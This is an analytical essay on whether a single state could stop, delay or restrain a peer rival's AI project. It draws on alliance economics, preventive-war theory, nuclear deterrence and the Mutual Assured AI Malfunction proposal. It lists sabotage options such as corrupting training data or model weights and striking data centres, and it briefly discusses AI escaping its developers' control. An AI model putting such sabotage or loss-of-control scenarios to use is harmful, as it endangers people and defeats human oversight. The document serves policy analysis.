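# Can one state stop a rival great power's AI project?

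## What stopping a rival's AI project would mean

A government that fears another country's artificial intelligence (AI) programme can try to halt it by cutting off its supply of computer chips, by sabotage or, in the extreme, by bombing. A strong state can sometimes do this to a weak one alone and bear all the consequences itself. Stopping a near-equal is harder because the rival has nuclear weapons and can hit back. Its computers are on its own soil, in many places or in hardened sites, and it has capable AI of its own to help it defend and rebuild. If these risks and obstacles are greater than any one state will accept, the remaining options are action by a coalition and limits that the rivals accept from each other. The United States and China are the main case, and the argument has to hold both for Washington trying to stop a project in China and for Beijing trying to stop one in the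 United States.

The projects that cause the most alarm aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or at superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), uses a stricter definition. He counts a system as AGI only if it can also improve itself and create new applications autonomously, because forecasts of explosive growth and transformed militaries depend on those abilities. A rival might build AGI in the looser sense without much changing, so a worried government would want to stop it from building AGI in Mueller's sense.

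### Peers, and what "stop" can mean

A peer, or near-peer, is a state close enough in military, economic and technical strength to do very great harm to any state that attacks it. Defence planners have used stricter tests. In *The Emergence of Peer Competitors*, Szayna, Byman and colleagues (2001) defined a full peer by looking at its power, motivation and global scale, and at whether the outcome of a conflict would be in doubt. They also studied how a dominant power might handle a "proto-peer", a state that could become a peer. They found that too much confrontation risks making an enemy of a state that might have stayed neutral, and that too much conciliation may speed a competitor's growth.

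Defining a peer by the harm it could do to an attacker is looser, since a state can be ruinous to attack long before it could win a war. North Korea would fit this definition, though nobody would call it a peer. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, notes that it has about 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of that of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Nuclear weapons therefore provide some of a peer's protection regardless of the size of its economy. A real peer can also replace lost equipment, defend its networks and retaliate through trade.

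Stopping a project means ending it for good. Delaying it means setting it back for some period, after which its owner carries on. Restraining it means getting the owner to limit it, by choice or under pressure. An attack that set a rival's project back two years would succeed in delaying it but fail to stop it, so two people could agree on every fact about the attack and still disagree about whether it "worked".

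The literature shifts between these meanings. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They write of disabling projects, but they hope for a standoff that postpones superintelligence and gives states a reason to accept inspection, which is delay followed by restraint. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models missile strikes on computing, scores attacks by the time they gain, and summarizes its finding as "delay, not denial". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* drops the threat of preventive war (war begun now because a rival may be more dangerous later) and relies on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

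The claim that no single state can stop a peer is therefore easiest to defend when "stop" means ending the peer's AI project permanently. Delaying the project is easier, and may be enough for a government that only needs time to catch up or negotiate. Repeated delays could come close to stopping the project, but the attacker would have to spend resources and risk retaliation each time.

### The parts of an AI project

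A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer produces them by running a training program over huge quantities of data on many thousands of specialised chips. The chips and the data centres that house and power them are called compute. A project also needs staff and algorithms, which are the methods that determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields.

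Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory that lists the inputs to a country's AI capability: chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. An adversary can put pressure on each. The scale can be counted in physical equipment. One standard cabinet in the model holds 32 graphics processors, which together perform about 128 petaFLOPS, or 128 million billion calculations a second. Mueller's longer list of targets includes chip factories, transmission lines, plants that make products containing AI, and people from researchers to investors.

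These parts differ in what an attacker can do to them and in how the owner can recover.

| Part | What an attacker can do | What the owner can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Withhold new ones; destroy installed ones | Buy, make or smuggle others; hand the survivors to the leading project |
| Chip factories | Bomb or sabotage them; withhold their equipment | Rebuild over years; rely on chips already installed |
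| Data centres | Strike the buildings; disrupt the cooling | Build more, elsewhere or underground |
| Power and water | Damage plants and lines; stir up local opposition | Repair them; add other supplies |
| Staff | Recruit, threaten or kill them | Protect the rest; hire and train others |
| Algorithms | Steal them | Go on using them |
| Trained models | Steal, corrupt or delete the weights | Restore a copy or train again |

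Theft differs from the other entries in the table because a spy who copies a model's weights helps his own country catch up, but the owner keeps the model and loses no time. Destruction does delay the owner, but it works only on physical things. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* points out that strikes on computing cannot undo algorithmic progress already made. Rebuilding from surviving equipment, new production and retained knowledge is called reconstitution, and much of the later evidence concerns how fast it happens. Recovery is most likely to be difficult if chip factories are destroyed. The paper's model includes fewer than ten or so at the frontier, which makes them a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. However, attacking them reduces only future chip production.

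Data centres are not especially hard to hit. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Those facilities were American-owned but outside the United States. Most American and Chinese data centres will be in their home countries, which, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power, so the March 2026 drone strikes are poor evidence of how it would end.

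### Why a data centre is not an enrichment plant

People usually compare AI projects to nuclear weapons programs, and in particular to the plants that enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, because both are physical, require complex manufacturing, and matter in quantity. As evidence that the quantity of chips matters, they cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests.

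The comparison is weaker when it comes to choosing what to attack. An enrichment plant does one kind of work, so outsiders who find it know roughly what it is for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contrast this observable, specialised infrastructure with AI, whose civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often identical in function. Data centres are easy to find, at least while frontier training needs enormous ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily spot undeclared sites. It is much harder to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, doubts that outside observation alone could show whether a site is doing civilian or military work.

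A trained model can also run in many places at once from copies of the same file, whereas enriched uranium sits in one place and a weapon uses it up. Better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given level of AI, while the amount of fissile material needed for a simple bomb does not shrink much from year to year. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) forecasts, without giving a date, that these gains and progress in spreading training over many sites will make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. If that happens, a state trying to stop a rival would lose the target that most resembles an enrichment plant.

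### What one state can do

A single government has roughly four kinds of instrument, here from the mildest to the most violent.

1. Export controls. The government forbids its companies to sell the rival advanced chips, the machines and software for making them, or time on large computers abroad. Brundage adds the possibility of chips that the supplier can switch off remotely.
2. Economic pressure. Tariffs, limits on financial transactions, visa bans and embargoes reach beyond the AI industry, as would a cut in supplies of critical minerals.
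3. Covert and cyber sabotage. Insiders can tamper with training data or weights, and hackers can quietly degrade a training run or, more visibly, attack cooling and power. Mueller includes assassination. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds information operations that feed local resentment of data centres and of the power and water projects behind them.
4. Military strikes. Missiles can hit data centres, power stations and chip factories, and a state that finds this insufficient can widen the war.

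Brundage describes many of these measures as ways for a group of states to enforce agreed safety standards, so listing them does not mean he endorses one state acting alone. The two rivals also have different tools. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* argues that the United States has tighter control over chips than China has over rare earths and other critical materials, for which substitutes are easier to find. On this view, a Chinese government trying to slow the United States would run out of non-violent options sooner than an American government trying to slow China.

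The argument about peers also applies more strongly to some items on the list than to others. A state can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for a large missile attack, but not for a refused export licence. Sabotage lies in between, and Mueller says the response to it depends partly on how extreme the act is and how clearly the victim can tell who did it. The victim's declared policy matters too, because a rival has to guess how far it can go if the victim has not said how it would respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a significant gap in American strategy here and calls for credible commitments to specific responses if someone steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure.

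### Why a government might try, and why it might not

One motive for stopping a rival's project is fear for the country's own military position. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "strategic monopoly", in which AI helps one state escape nuclear retaliation by finding the other's submarines and mobile missiles or shooting down whatever it launches. Another motive is fear that the rival will lose control of its own system. Here they worry about AI that does AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working at 100 times human pace, and note that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year, too fast for dependable oversight.

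A government that worries only about military position can solve its problem by building advanced AI before its rival does. If it also worries about losing control of AI, being first isn't enough, because its own project carries the same danger. It then has more reason to accept limits on both sides.

Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether such fears could lead to war, either to secure AGI's advantages or to deny them to a rival. Others doubt that the advantages would be so large. Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states, because a disarming first strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right and no one can rehearse it. Turning even brilliant designs into military power would still require factories, budgets and cooperation between quarrelling organisations. CNAS's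 *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, though it advises American officials to rehearse when and how they might stop China from developing it.

If the doubters are right, the argument against acting alone gets stronger, since the attacker would take on the risks of attacking a peer for a smaller gain. But leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller stresses, and a mistaken belief in imminent dominance could start a war as easily as a correct one. He also raises the possibility that Beijing would not want to interfere at all. It might prefer to let American companies pay for the early development and then copy their work, in which case sabotage would damage what its spies were trying to steal.

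### The three conditions

The case against unilateral action rests on three claims about the rival: its compute is hard to destroy in any lasting way, its nuclear weapons deter the attempt, and its own AI helps it resist. If one claim is false, the others can still be true. For instance, nuclear weapons might still protect data centres that were easy to destroy.

The claim about compute is weakest while training stays concentrated. Modern War Institute warns of economies coming to depend on a few dozen giant campuses. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current defence protects above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and that burying them would make construction take three to five times as long and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars. These obstacles are serious, but perhaps not prohibitive for a great power that believes its survival is at stake. It would count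 against the claim if a rival could not split frontier training between distant sites and needed many years to replace what it lost.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But it adds that either might take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage. Nuclear deterrence could also fail if an attacker kept its attacks too small or too deniable to provoke a major reply. Past attacks on nuclear-armed states that met only a limited response would count against the claim that deterrence protects a rival's AI project, and so would real progress toward a disarming first strike.

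The rival's own AI is the newest of the three and has the least evidence behind it. A state with strong AI might use it to find intruders in its networks, speed up repairs and make up lost research time. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, and warns that deterrence would then depend on missile threats alone, which it considers dangerously unstable. AI also helps the attacker, and Fearon thinks the net effect is unclear when both sides have similar capabilities. The rival could not rely on its AI if the leader's AI could reliably break into well-defended projects guarded by it, or if an attack left the rival with too little compute to run its defences and its research at once.

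## Theory: when one state will pay to restrain another

When a strong country forces a weak one to give up a dangerous weapons programme, every other country that felt threatened becomes safer too, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others, and no one can exclude countries that did not contribute. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for another to act. Sometimes one large state still acts alone, but the standard explanation for this relies on conditions that may not hold when the target is nearly as powerful.

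### Why the largest state pays

The classic account is Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), a study of why the United States devoted a larger share of its income to defence than its European allies in NATO did, although they were much closer to the Soviet army. Olson and Zeckhauser thought national self-interest might explain the difference, which some people attributed to American moral superiority or the allies' irresponsibility.

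They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same costs. Each buys defence up to the point where another unit would be worth less to it than the price. Big Atlantis values each unit more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would buy ten units on its own and Little Atlantis would buy four. Once they are allies, each benefits from the other's forces, and fourteen units is more than either wants to pay for. Big Atlantis cuts back until the total is ten. Little Atlantis now has more than twice the defence it would have bought for itself, so it buys none, and Big Atlantis pays for all ten units.

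The split is less extreme once the model includes income. An ally that gets free protection is in effect richer and may spend part of the gain on arms, while the ally that pays has less left and wants to stop sooner. Little Atlantis then contributes something, though still less than its proportional share. The two allies also buy fewer arms in total than would be best for them jointly, because each weighs the cost of another unit against only its own benefit.

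Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on the 14 NATO members that had defence budgets in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match), which is statistically significant but loose. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7 percent. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which Olson and Zeckhauser cite as an example of a national goal unrelated to NATO.

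The large ally cannot easily make the others contribute more. They have little reason to believe it would withhold its own contribution, because it would lose more than they would. Olson and Zeckhauser found one exception to this lopsided sharing. In an all-out war, or a period of exceptional insecurity, countries may want all the defence they can get. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even though American mobilisation was giving it more and more allied strength without extra effort of its own. Allies who were badly frightened of a rival's AI project might do the same.

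### One stabiliser, or a small group

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied similar reasoning to the world economy in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the system and the United States was unwilling to. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to other countries' unsold goods, continue lending abroad in bad times, and supply cash during financial panics. He thought one country had to do this, because two or three could each leave it to the others.

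Political scientists developed the idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and orderly international system depends on one dominant state, the hegemon. Its main support came from Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the middle of the twentieth, which were both unusually dominant when trade was unusually open. Two cases cannot rule out other explanations, but the theory does describe a recognisable pattern. In this pattern, which can be called hegemonic provision, a single dominant state supplies a benefit that many share, such as halting a dangerous programme, and pays most of the cost.

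Duncan Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the theory assumes, probably wrongly, that states cannot act collectively. He used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline can leave states better off as a group and distribute the gains better. While one state dwarfs the rest, a middle-sized state can free ride, because the hegemon will provide the shared benefit regardless. Once the hegemon has declined, that benefit may disappear unless a few middle-sized states contribute, and a small group can then take over the hegemon's role. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported Snidal's conclusion but thought his defence of it ill-founded, and offered a different model. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that something like this happened in the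 mid-1970s, when a group of great powers replaced the United States as hegemon.

Snidal makes a good objection to the claim that order needs a hegemon, but it is less helpful to a government that wants to stop a peer. His small group consists of the states best able to contribute, and with AI, one of those states is the target. China would not join the United States in attacking China's own data centres. A group that excluded China would still have to fight a peer, and a group that included China would have to rely on each member limiting itself.

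### Best shots and weakest links

Alliance defence is roughly the sum of members' contributions, so every division that any member adds makes the total larger. Other public goods combine contributions differently. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1985) writes the weakest-link case as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is the amount that everyone gets. The lowest contribution sets the level, as when each landholder on a low island maintains a stretch of the sea wall. In the best-shot case, X = max xᵢ, so only the largest contribution counts.

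Scott Barrett's *Why cooperate?*, a book on how states supply global public goods, calls best-shot goods "single best efforts". As Anomaly explains in *Book Review* (2009), Barrett's examples include a missile system to divert an asteroid and a satellite navigation system, which one capable country can build for everybody. Polio eradication is a weakest-link good, because the disease survives if a single country fails to eliminate it. Goods such as slowing climate change fall between the two, because they need the efforts of many states but can be supplied without the help of a small state such as Monaco.

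Disarming a weak state seems to depend on the single best effort. Several powers may be able to do it, but only one needs to, and a second attack on a ruined reactor adds nothing. Restraint among peers seems to depend more on the weakest link, the state that holds back least. Suppose the United States and China each decide how many years to hold off from training the most dangerous kind of model. If the United States holds off for five years and China for none, the world gets no years without such training, and it would still get none if the United States held off for ten. No other state can abstain on behalf of either one.

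Some laboratory evidence suggests that a good everybody must supply can be easier to obtain than one that a single contributor can supply. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding would be lowest when the smallest contribution determines the result (the weakest-link rule) and highest when the largest does (the best-shot rule). Under the weakest-link rule, a player who holds back spoils the result for himself as well, whereas under the best-shot rule everybody is tempted to wait for someone else to contribute. A dominant state can overcome that temptation if its own stake is so large that waiting makes no sense.

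The result is encouraging for mutual restraint only if both rivals want what restraint produces. The players in a public-goods experiment all gain from the good, but a government that expects to win a race may not want everyone to stop. Barrett covers mutual restraint and weakest links in separate chapters, and the incentives differ. In a true weakest-link problem, each party wants to do its share as long as it trusts the others to do theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by cheating whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody cheated.

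The motives described earlier determine which problem Washington and Beijing have. If both mainly fear losing control of AI, each would want to stop if the other did, but they lack assurance. If both think a lone racer would gain military dominance, each has a reason to keep going while the other holds back. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) analysed a prisoner's dilemma with many countries and proved that only a "small" number can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. That number depends on the problem, and the limit ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more. Having only two serious contenders at the frontier therefore helps, but does not guarantee success.

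### When an attack is worth its price

The weakest-link comparison is incomplete because Washington, though it cannot choose abstention on Beijing's behalf, could in principle impose a period of it by sabotage or bombing. The comparison holds only if forcing a peer to stop is not worth the spending and harm involved. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, the cost to an ally is what it spends on its own forces. Attacking another country's AI project, unlike deflecting an asteroid, also brings retaliation. The harm from retaliation falls mainly on the attacker, while everyone who feared the project benefits.

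A simple condition brings these costs together. A state that looks only to its own interests has reason to attack if

vD − c − qL > 0

where v is the value to the attacker of a year's delay, D is the number of years the attack gains, c is the direct cost of carrying it out, q is the chance of major retaliation, and L is the loss if that retaliation comes. Setting the left side to zero gives the break-even chance of retaliation, above which the attack is not worth making:

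q = (vD − c)/L

The numbers below are illustrative. They are in an arbitrary common unit, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Case | v | D | c | L | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak target | 100 | 2 | 20 | 1,000 | 18% |
| Peer | 100 | 2 | 60 | 10,000 | 1.4% |
| Peer whose success the attacker sees as a catastrophe | 5,000 | 2 | 60 | 10,000 | 99% |

In the first case, two years' delay is worth 200, and subtracting 20 for the attack leaves a gain of 180. Major retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000, so the attacker can accept up to an 18 percent chance of it. Against a peer, the same delay leaves a gain of only 140 and the possible loss is 10,000, so a 1.4 percent chance of retaliation cancels the gain.

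Nearly all of that fall comes from L. If the peer's data centres were as easy to attack as the weak state's, so that c stayed at 20, the break-even would still be only 1.8 percent. On these figures, the threat of retaliation protects a peer far more than hardened or scattered computing does. Scattered computing would matter more if it shortened D. If the attack gained seven months instead of two years, the delay would be worth about 58, which is less than c, so the attack would not be worthwhile even with no risk of retaliation. Later sections cover the evidence on how long such a delay would last and how likely and how bad retaliation would be.

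The condition also reproduces the shortfall that Olson and Zeckhauser described. Because the attacker counts only its own benefit, it will refuse some attacks that would be worth their cost to the group as a whole. If four other states valued the delay as highly as the attacker did, and it counted their benefit too, v would be 500 and the break-even would rise to 9.4 percent.

Washington and Beijing would put different numbers into the formula. A government that is behind may value each year of delay more. But *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* argues that China has fewer non-violent means of slowing the United States. If so, China would have to accept a higher c or q for the same delay.

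### If the rival's success looks like a catastrophe

In the last row of the table, v is 5,000 and everything else about the peer is unchanged. The break-even rises to about 99 percent, and with v above 5,030 the attack would seem worthwhile even if major retaliation were certain. The break-even is so high because two years at 5,000 a year come to 10,000, exactly the loss from retaliation. A leader with these values thinks that leaving the rival alone for two years would be as bad as the war.

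The theoretical case against attacking a peer alone therefore depends heavily on how much governments fear the peer's success, and the fear need not be extreme to matter. At v = 1,000 the break-even is already 19 percent, about the same as for the weak target, because ten times as much fear roughly offsets the peer's ability to do ten times the damage.

Whether such a fear would be well founded depends on the two factors that make up v: the loss from a catastrophe and the amount by which a year's delay lowers its probability. Suppose the loss from the catastrophe would be 100,000, ten times the loss from retaliation. Each year of delay must then lower the probability by five percentage points for v to be 5,000, but by only a tenth of a point for v to be 100.

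A government could be right that the danger is large and still be wrong about how much delay reduces it. If the attack only postpones the disaster, the gain is two more ordinary years. The delay lowers the probability of disaster only if somebody uses the time, for instance to make AI systems easier to control or to negotiate limits. An attacker that fears losing control of AI would have to hold back its own project too. The attack could even raise the probability of disaster if the rival rebuilt in secret and in a hurry.

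An attacker that fears its rival's military dominance only has to stay level, so delay is more directly useful to it. The value of v then depends on whether AI would bring dominance at all. Hendrycks and colleagues' "strategic monopoly" would justify a very high v, while Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike point to a much lower one. No state has ever had such a system, so there is no past case to judge by. A v of 5,000 seems to require several uncertain things to be true together. A v well above 100 requires much less, so the 1.4 percent in the table should not be very reassuring.

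Anyone who raises v to allow for the end of civilisation should also reconsider L. An L of 10,000 may be reasonable for a limited reply but far too low for a general nuclear war. If L is 100,000, the same as the catastrophe, the break-even falls to 9.9 percent even with v at 5,000. L also depends on v, because a rival that shares the attacker's belief that AI is decisively important will see the attack as a threat to its own survival and is likely to reply accordingly.

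A government can lose by overestimating v or by underestimating it. For the peer in the table, with L at 10,000 and a 30 percent chance of retaliation, a government that believes v is 5,000 expects a net gain of 6,940 from attacking. If v is actually 100, the attack carries an expected loss of 2,860. If v is 5,000 but the government believes it is 100 and leaves the rival alone, it forgoes the 6,940. On these numbers underestimating v is the worse mistake, which is a fair point in favor of attacking. But a government that waits can usually reconsider next year, at least until the rival succeeds, while it cannot take back an attack.

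There are also reasons to expect the error to be towards too much fear. If several governments could each make the attack, the one with the highest estimate of v is the most likely to act, and its estimate is also the most likely to be too high. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that large nations, because they know their efforts can decide events, will continually need to stress the urgency of their struggle. They had the Cold War in mind, but officials who want money for an AI race have the same incentive.

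Finally, a positive result shows only that attacking is better than doing nothing. Another measure could be better still, even for a government whose extreme fear makes it value delay highly. Suppose a quieter measure had the same direct cost as the attack but gained eighteen months instead of two years and carried a 1 percent chance of major retaliation instead of 30 percent. With v at 5,000, it would yield 7,340, compared with 6,940 from the attack.

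### Coercion and private gain

So far the large state has been paying for a benefit that others enjoy. Snidal separated this benevolent strand of hegemonic stability theory from a coercive one, in which the hegemon uses its power to make other states contribute. Hausken and Plümper's *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* also treats the two kinds of leadership as distinct possibilities. Real hegemons combine the two. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes the spread of nuclear weapons as the product of many prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, and argues that the superpowers could design an optimal mix of threats and bribes in response.

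Under hegemonic provision, the hegemon can use coercion to shift part of c onto its allies. It has less control over who bears L, because the rival chooses what to hit. Threats and bribes are harder to use on a peer than on a small state with a local enemy. Threatening a peer again risks retaliation, and there may be no bribe large enough to make a state give up a project it thinks decisive.

A state may also act for its own gain. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler 1993) surveys a "joint product" model, in which military spending brings a country private benefits as well as shared ones, alongside the pure public-good model. Olson and Zeckhauser had already concluded from the possibility of private benefits that allies who distrust each other may keep larger forces, so a less friendly alliance can end up with more arms.

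Attacking a rival's AI project would also benefit the attacker privately, through a longer lead, larger markets and more influence over everyone who needs AI from abroad. These benefits are all part of v, so a state might act alone in attacking a peer even if it cared nothing for the safety of others. A theory that treats stopping the project purely as a public good will underestimate how often states are tempted to attack.

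It is also doubtful whether the result would be a public good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the term to cover bans that many people do not clearly want, such as a ban on therapeutic cloning. The same objection applies here, because countries that use Chinese models, or that fear depending on American ones, might count an American attack on China's project as a loss. Other countries could say the same of a Chinese attack on an American project. If the attacker collects most of the gains, its allies have less reason to contribute and the victim has more reason to retaliate, so the private gains that raise v may well raise q too.

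## Theory: attacking the project of a nuclear-armed state

War harms both sides, so two rivals can usually divide what they are disputing in a way that leaves each better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was that a state may be unable to bind itself to a settlement. A rising state can promise not to use its future strength, but its rival knows that nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is the usual explanation for preventive war.

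### A promise the stronger state need not keep

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are disputing something worth 100. Today the declining state would win a war 80 percent of the time, and each side would lose 20 in the fighting, whoever won. The declining state can therefore expect 60 from a war, and the rising state can expect nothing. Both would do better with a split that gave the declining state 70 and the rising state 30.

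In a few years the odds will have reversed. The rising state could then expect 60 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 30, and the declining state would keep 40 at most. Unless the declining state places a high value on the years before the change, it does better by fighting now, when it can expect 60. It therefore attacks, even though both sides would have preferred a lasting 70–30 split to war.

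Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war. In the example, the shift is worth 60, more than the 40 that the two sides together would lose by fighting. If power shifted slowly, the rising state could make up for each small change with a concession. AI would produce a large, rapid shift if progress sped up sharply once AI systems did the research.

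Winning the war in the example settles the dispute for good, but destroying data centres only postpones the shift in power. Once the rival has rebuilt, the attacker faces the same choice again, against a state that now has a grievance and better defences.

### What a second strike changes

Now suppose that both states have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A war would do 1,000 in damage to each of them instead of 20. The declining state would expect to lose 920 by fighting today, so it would be better off giving up the entire 100. The rising state would lose just as much by fighting later, so its new strength does not help it much. The shift in power is still worth 60, but that is small compared with the damage from a war.

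These figures rest on the assumption that any war would be nuclear. Bombing a data centre would create only a risk of nuclear war, so the cost condition in the previous section includes a probability of retaliation.

Fearon returned to nuclear weapons thirty years later in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He compares an intense conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He says a conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but Fearon sees no sign that this has helped it make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons.

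A government that believed its survival depended on its AI project would accept a very high risk of nuclear war to keep it. An attacker would have to care about stopping the project at least as much as the owner cared about continuing it. The attacker might, if it also thought its survival was at stake, but then both sides would accept as much risk as they could bear.

### Would AGI end mutual vulnerability?

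This reasoning assumes that nuclear forces on both sides would survive the arrival of AGI. Fearon thinks they would, because so many things have to go right at once for a disarming first strike to succeed.

An attacker's chance of destroying every target falls quickly as the number of targets grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has to destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers at about the same time. If each attack on a submarine succeeds 95 percent of the time, each attack on a launcher succeeds 99 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the attacker destroys all of them only 22 percent of the time. If AI raises each of those chances to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying everything rises to about 90 percent. That leaves a one in ten chance that something survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. Without a rehearsal,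 the attacker has no good way to learn whether its true success rate per attack is 99.9 percent or 95 percent. Failures also might not be independent, because one software fault could ruin many attacks at once.

Fearon lists ways the defender can make the attacker's task even harder, such as decoys, random movement, hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, and weapons hidden at sea. He also repeats a suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Hackers might disable a country's nuclear command system, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled in or delivered by underwater drone.

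This argument implies that attacking a rival's data centres is dangerous, because the rival will still have nuclear forces to retaliate with. It also implies that a government has less need to attack, because its own nuclear forces will still prevent the rival from using AGI to conquer it. Fearon concludes that the prospect of another state getting AGI first does not justify extreme measures.

Fearon's argument weakens the military motive for stopping a rival's AI project, but it gives a government no reason to worry less about an AI system escaping its makers' control. He says he has no considered view on AI that threatens security by acting on its own, and a submarine does nothing to prevent it.

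### The case that AI could erode the second strike

LawAI argues that nuclear deterrence matters more to the AGI race than AGI does. In its view, if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI undermines deterrence, states will take great risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike, whoever is ahead. The second possibility deserves attention even if Fearon is right that a perfect disarming strike is unattainable.

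An attacker might accept less than complete protection from retaliation. Fearon accepts that AGI could reduce the damage a state should expect from retaliation if the other side did not adapt. He expects it to adapt, but at a speed that depends on politics and organisation. A state's submarines could become exposed before it had built decoys to protect them. China has a smaller nuclear force than the United States, so it may have more to fear from a few years of such vulnerability.

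Some of the remedies Fearon mentions are frightening in themselves, such as hiding small nuclear devices in an enemy's country and programming missiles to need no contact after launch. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other will shoot first. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

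Fearon also refuses to debate scenarios in which an AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. If such a machine were coming, he says, the only rational course would be to destroy all AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with it. This is a fair complaint about unlimited speculation, but it does not show what the limits of superintelligence are. Fearon offers some bounds, such as the impossibility of predicting a coin toss made in private, and admits they are loose.

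Even if AI threatens a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, bombing a rival's data centres is an odd way to protect that ability. The attack would have to come early, while both states' nuclear weapons were still reliable, so the attacker would risk nuclear war to avoid a later weakness. More submarines, better decoys and command systems cut off from outside networks would address the same threat at much lower risk, provided there was time to build them.

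### How mutual sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the possibility of lost deterrence more seriously, and they propose a second kind of deterrence to prevent it. Their argument for MAIM, published in March 2025, goes roughly like this:

1. A state that automates AI research might reach superintelligence quickly. It would then dominate its rivals or lose control of the system.
2. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would act beforehand.
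3. They have the means to act, because AI projects are easy to disrupt.
4. A government that expects its rivals to wreck a bid for dominance has little reason to make one.
5. If neither side can win by racing, both have a reason to accept inspection and limits.

Rivals would climb an escalation ladder of increasingly severe actions, starting with spying, then covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power, missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain the ladder to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what goes on inside them. A government that felt it had to act could then do so with less risk of misunderstanding and fewer deaths.

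In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reads the proposal as a forecast that great powers will use force to stop a rival's race to superintelligence. That forecast could be right even if the proposal were bad policy. Hendrycks and colleagues mean the proposal as both a forecast and a policy. They think the standoff is already forming, and they recommend measures to keep it stable.

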